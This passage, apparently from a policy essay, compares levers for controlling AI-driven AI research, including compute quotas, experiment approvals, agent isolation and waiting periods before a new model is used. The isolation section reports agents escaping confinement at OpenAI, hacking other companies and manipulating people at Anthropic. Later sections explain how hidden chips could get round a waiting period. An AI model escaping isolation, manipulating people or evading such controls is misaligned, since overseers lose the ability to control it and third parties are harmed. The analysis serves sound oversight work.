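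GPU-hours are also easy to add up, but the total is becoming a worse guide to how much progress the compute produces. Epoch AI made this point in 2025 about laws that regulate models by their training compute. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The related model o1, which had extra reasoning training and more time to think, scored 77 percent. That extra training probably used less than a tenth of the compute of GPT-4o's pretraining, and the same amount of additional pretraining would have made almost no difference. Two teams with equal compute quotas can therefore improve a model's capabilities by very different amounts.

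The concentration of chip supply helps a manager least, because a team that loses its compute quota may be able to rent more from a cloud provider with just a credit card. It makes export controls effective because a country that loses access to TSMC's chips can't quickly replace them.

Sastry and colleagues also recommend exempting small-scale compute from controls, partly to protect people's privacy. A company has less reason to exempt small jobs on its own clusters, since they make up most of what its agents run.

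### Six levers compared

Even if compute is easier to control than data or talent, limiting it may not be the best way to control research. People can also set research goals, approve individual experiments, limit which models may do research, isolate agents from networks and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or delay using a new model to build the next one.

| Lever | What it affects | How fast it acts | Can it single out dangerous work? | How easy is it to check? | As AI improves |
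|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit compute | All research that needs chips | At once | Only by size | Easy for amounts, hard for purposes | Weaker if agents need less compute, stronger if they do all the labour |
| Choose goals | Every project, but not each step | When a project starts | Yes | Very hard | Weaker if people defer to AI |
| Approve experiments | Every job that people review | Before each job | Yes, if reviewers understand it | Easy for approvals, hard for their quality | Weaker, with more and harder jobs to review |
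| Limit which model does research | All help from barred models | At once | By model, not by subject | Hard without complete compute records | Stronger, but more expensive |
| Isolate agents | Mainly what they do outside their workspace | At once | It blocks escape and theft, not dangerous research | Testers can find gaps but not rule them out | Weaker, as agents find more ways out |
| Delay a new model's use | Help from the newest model | When a new model is ready | By model, not by subject | Hard without complete compute records | Stronger while progress speeds up |

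The table's entries are judgements, and the first row assumes a limit on all research compute, not only the agents' share. A compute limit does best on coverage and on measuring amounts, and poorly on singling out dangerous work. The two limits on models come closest to matching it.

### Goals and approvals

Of these levers, only choosing goals can steer research towards a subject as well as away from one. It needs no chips, and people still have an advantage at it, since experienced researchers judge research proposals better than the models tested so far.

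But a goal doesn't determine which tasks an agent will do to reach it. Anthropic describes agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. A researcher might ask one of them to make a model cheaper to run. The agent could divide that goal into 30 tasks that no person chose, and one of them could make research agents much faster.

Requiring human approval for every experiment would close this gap, but even five-minute reviews would occupy about four people in the invented example. Five minutes may also be too short to recognise a dangerous idea.

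Larger decisions are difficult too. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law under which the US government could block frontier training runs and releases that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports that power but thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid contested judgement calls. A company that reviewed only its largest experiments would have fewer such calls to make and more time for each.

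### Isolation

Isolation does little to slow research. The agents in Epoch AI's InnovationEval worked without internet access, and those in RSIGym could train models although their own workspace had no GPU. Isolation matters mainly because it protects the other limits, by keeping an agent from renting chips over the internet or copying a model's weights to run elsewhere.

Isolation had a poor record in 2026. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) reports that agents began breaking out of their confinement inside OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet, and were hacking other companies in July. It also describes a similar incident involving Anthropic, in which agents manipulated people. Yudkowsky and colleagues want to stop the development of superhuman AI, so they have a reason to stress these failures, but OpenAI and Hugging Face have both published accounts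 of the July break-in. If isolation fails, a compute quota that depends on it can fail too.

### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei opposes a pause in AI development but wants a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. In a passage that Lifland quotes, he proposes making companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

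Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) describes the gap between 14 days and 60 as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) thinks AI companies need to stop rather than slow down slightly, and considers the offer hopelessly inadequate.

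For each new model, the wait delays progress by less than its full length, because researchers keep working with the previous model. Suppose the new model makes research 50 percent faster than the old one. During a 60-day wait, researchers using the old model get as much done as they would in 40 days with the new one, so the wait delays them by 20 days. A 14-day wait would delay them by about 5 days.

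Those 20 days matter more as research speeds up. They add 10 percent to the time needed to build the next model if it would have taken 200 days, and 40 percent if it would have taken 50. A one-time cut in compute matters less over time, because the company's growing supply of chips makes up for it.

Lifland estimates the effect with the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, assuming that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which he calls generous:

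| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very wide ranges. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. This isn't an independent check, because it uses the same group's model.

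Dean and Larsen estimated that a 15 percent compute cap would delay progress by about a year, so by the group's own figures the cap delays progress more. But the longer wait adds roughly 1.5 to 3 months between the two milestones in the table, when AI is doing all the research. In Gan's equations, the cut to 15 percent added less than a month to the second half of the climb. The comparison is rough because the two models divide the climb differently, but it suggests that more of the delay from a wait comes when people most need the time.

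Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In Lifland's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks that estimate is slightly too low. The company's researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime.

A waiting period that bars everyone from using a new model for capability research also prevents the model from suggesting experiments to human researchers, which a limit on agents' compute does not. However, the older model can still do capability research itself and suggest experiments to people, on as many chips as the company likes.

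### A longer wait or a fixed level

The AI Futures Project has also suggested a nine-month wait. Another option is a freeze, which bars every model above a chosen capability level from AI research. A freeze doesn't expire, so the gap between the barred and permitted models keeps growing, which makes the freeze both stronger and more tempting to break over time.

elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate compute caps about as highly as waits and freezes, or slightly higher. They would combine them, since a cap slows research immediately and the limits on models matter more later. Because they belong to the group that proposed the cap, it is telling that they find the choice so close. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, prefers blocking a model's internal use to moving compute, mainly as part of a system in which companies have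 to assess each model's risks.

Limits on models have to define what counts as a new model. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes applying the waiting period to a whole family of models once any saved version is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A developer who wrongly claimed that a model wasn't covered would face a penalty.

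That proposal would let a company keep training the new model during the wait, because if training stopped, better methods would accumulate for the next run. This leaves some room for self-improvement, because reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers and could make it considerably more capable before the wait ended.

A rule that covers only internal use leaves another gap. If the developer sells the new model to customers during the wait, a competitor could use it for AI research before the developer's own staff are allowed to. A rule for the whole industry would have to cover customers' research too, which is much harder to observe.

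### Sacks's objection

David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that help the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argues that large developers can absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, while companies that make many small custom models can't (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

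This applies more to other parts of the plan than to the waiting period. Amodei also wants risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators inside each company, and a ten-person startup could hardly afford all of those. Waiting requires few staff, and a company that adapts small models for businesses wouldn't have a frontier model to withhold. But a startup that had reached the frontier with only a few months of funding left might suffer more from the wait than a large company would.

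Sacks has a stronger point about the compute threshold. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his criticism of a draft bill that treats any model trained with more than 10^25 operations as a frontier model. On H100s at 40 percent of full speed, that takes about 6.9 million GPU-hours, or around $17 million at $2.50 an hour. Many startups can raise that much, and more will cross the threshold as chips get cheaper. A rule based on whether a model is much more capable than earlier ones would avoid this problem, but someone would have to measure capability, and companies would dispute the results.

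In September, Sacks said that product liability, rather than an approval system, should discipline AI companies (reported in Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Amodei wants to keep liability but doesn't think it is enough alone (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). For research inside a company, Amodei has the better argument. A model used only by the company's staff and agents isn't a product anyone has bought. Courts can also act only after the harm has happened, and compensation won't help if that harm is a permanent loss of control over AI.

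### What compute limits get wrong

A compute limit also slows research that people want more of. If safety work makes up 12 percent of the agents' compute, the more likely reading of Anthropic's July figure, it accounts for about 227 of the 1,890 weekly experiments in the invented example. Halving the quota evenly would cut that to about 113. To keep all 227 under the halved quota, the company would have to reduce the other experiments by 57 percent. That would require sorting safety work from capability work, which is the hardest part of any cap.

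The limit would also miss dangerous work that needs little compute. Sastry and colleagues warn that developers can train narrow models with dangerous abilities, such as some with military uses, on far less compute than a frontier model takes. A reviewer who reads the proposal might stop such a project even though it would fit well within a quota.

Sceptics can also point to a survey from before research agents existed. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) asked more than 400 AI researchers in universities and industry what held their work back. More of them named talent than compute as important to a project's success, as a priority for extra funding and as a limit on which projects they took on. They also rejected projects for lack of data more often than for lack of compute. CSET concluded that compute isn't an all-purpose lever for promoting AI progress.

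The survey is good evidence that much AI research doesn't depend on huge clusters, and a limit on compute would do little to slow that work. It is weaker evidence about frontier companies. The respondents who used the most compute, whose work most resembles a frontier company's, worried more about getting enough of it and more often put it at the top of their budgets.

Research agents also blur the difference between talent and compute. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that as AI improves, more compute means more automated researchers as well as more experiments. The laboratories in CSET's survey had to hire people when they were short of talent. A company with capable agents can run more copies of them instead, so limiting its compute can also limit its talent. But as long as people still supply the best ideas, a company can get further on the same chips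 by hiring better researchers.

### Which levers need compute records?

Dean and Larsen divide rules for slowing AI into two groups. Some reduce an input, such as compute or the labour that AI supplies. Others require a safeguard that makes the inputs less productive, such as keeping a model's reasoning readable to people. Developers can use hidden chips to get around either kind of rule.

A waiting period is especially vulnerable. Under annawang's proposal, the developer sends an auditor a short digital fingerprint of a model's weights, and the wait starts from that date. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, so it proves which version the developer registered, but not that the model stayed unused. To check that the model stayed unused, the auditor needs a log of which model ran on every chip.

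The log for a waiting period has to be more complete than the log for a compute cap. In the hypothetical cluster of 10,000 GPUs, a log that misses 1 percent of the chips misses 100. Under a 20 percent cap, hiding those chips would raise the company's research share to 21 percent at most, which would barely speed up its research. But Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that running one copy of a model takes perhaps a few dozen chips. With 100 hidden chips, a company could run two or three copies of the forbidden model and have them advise its best researchers for the whole waiting period.

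Approvals need compute records too, though less precise ones. A reviewer can refuse an experiment, but only the scheduler's log shows whether someone ran it anyway. Isolation works without records, but they can reveal when it has failed, for example if GPU-hours are missing or a job has no owner. Choosing goals depends least on these records, because a manager learns more about a project's direction from its proposals and results than from its GPU-hours.

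Setting goals and requiring approvals lets people control what the research is about, which a compute limit alone does not. A company could give each approved goal its own compute budget, let agents run small experiments within it, and require a person to approve any large experiment. If reviewers then found that a project to make models cheaper to run had become a project to build faster research agents, they could stop it without cutting the safety team's compute.
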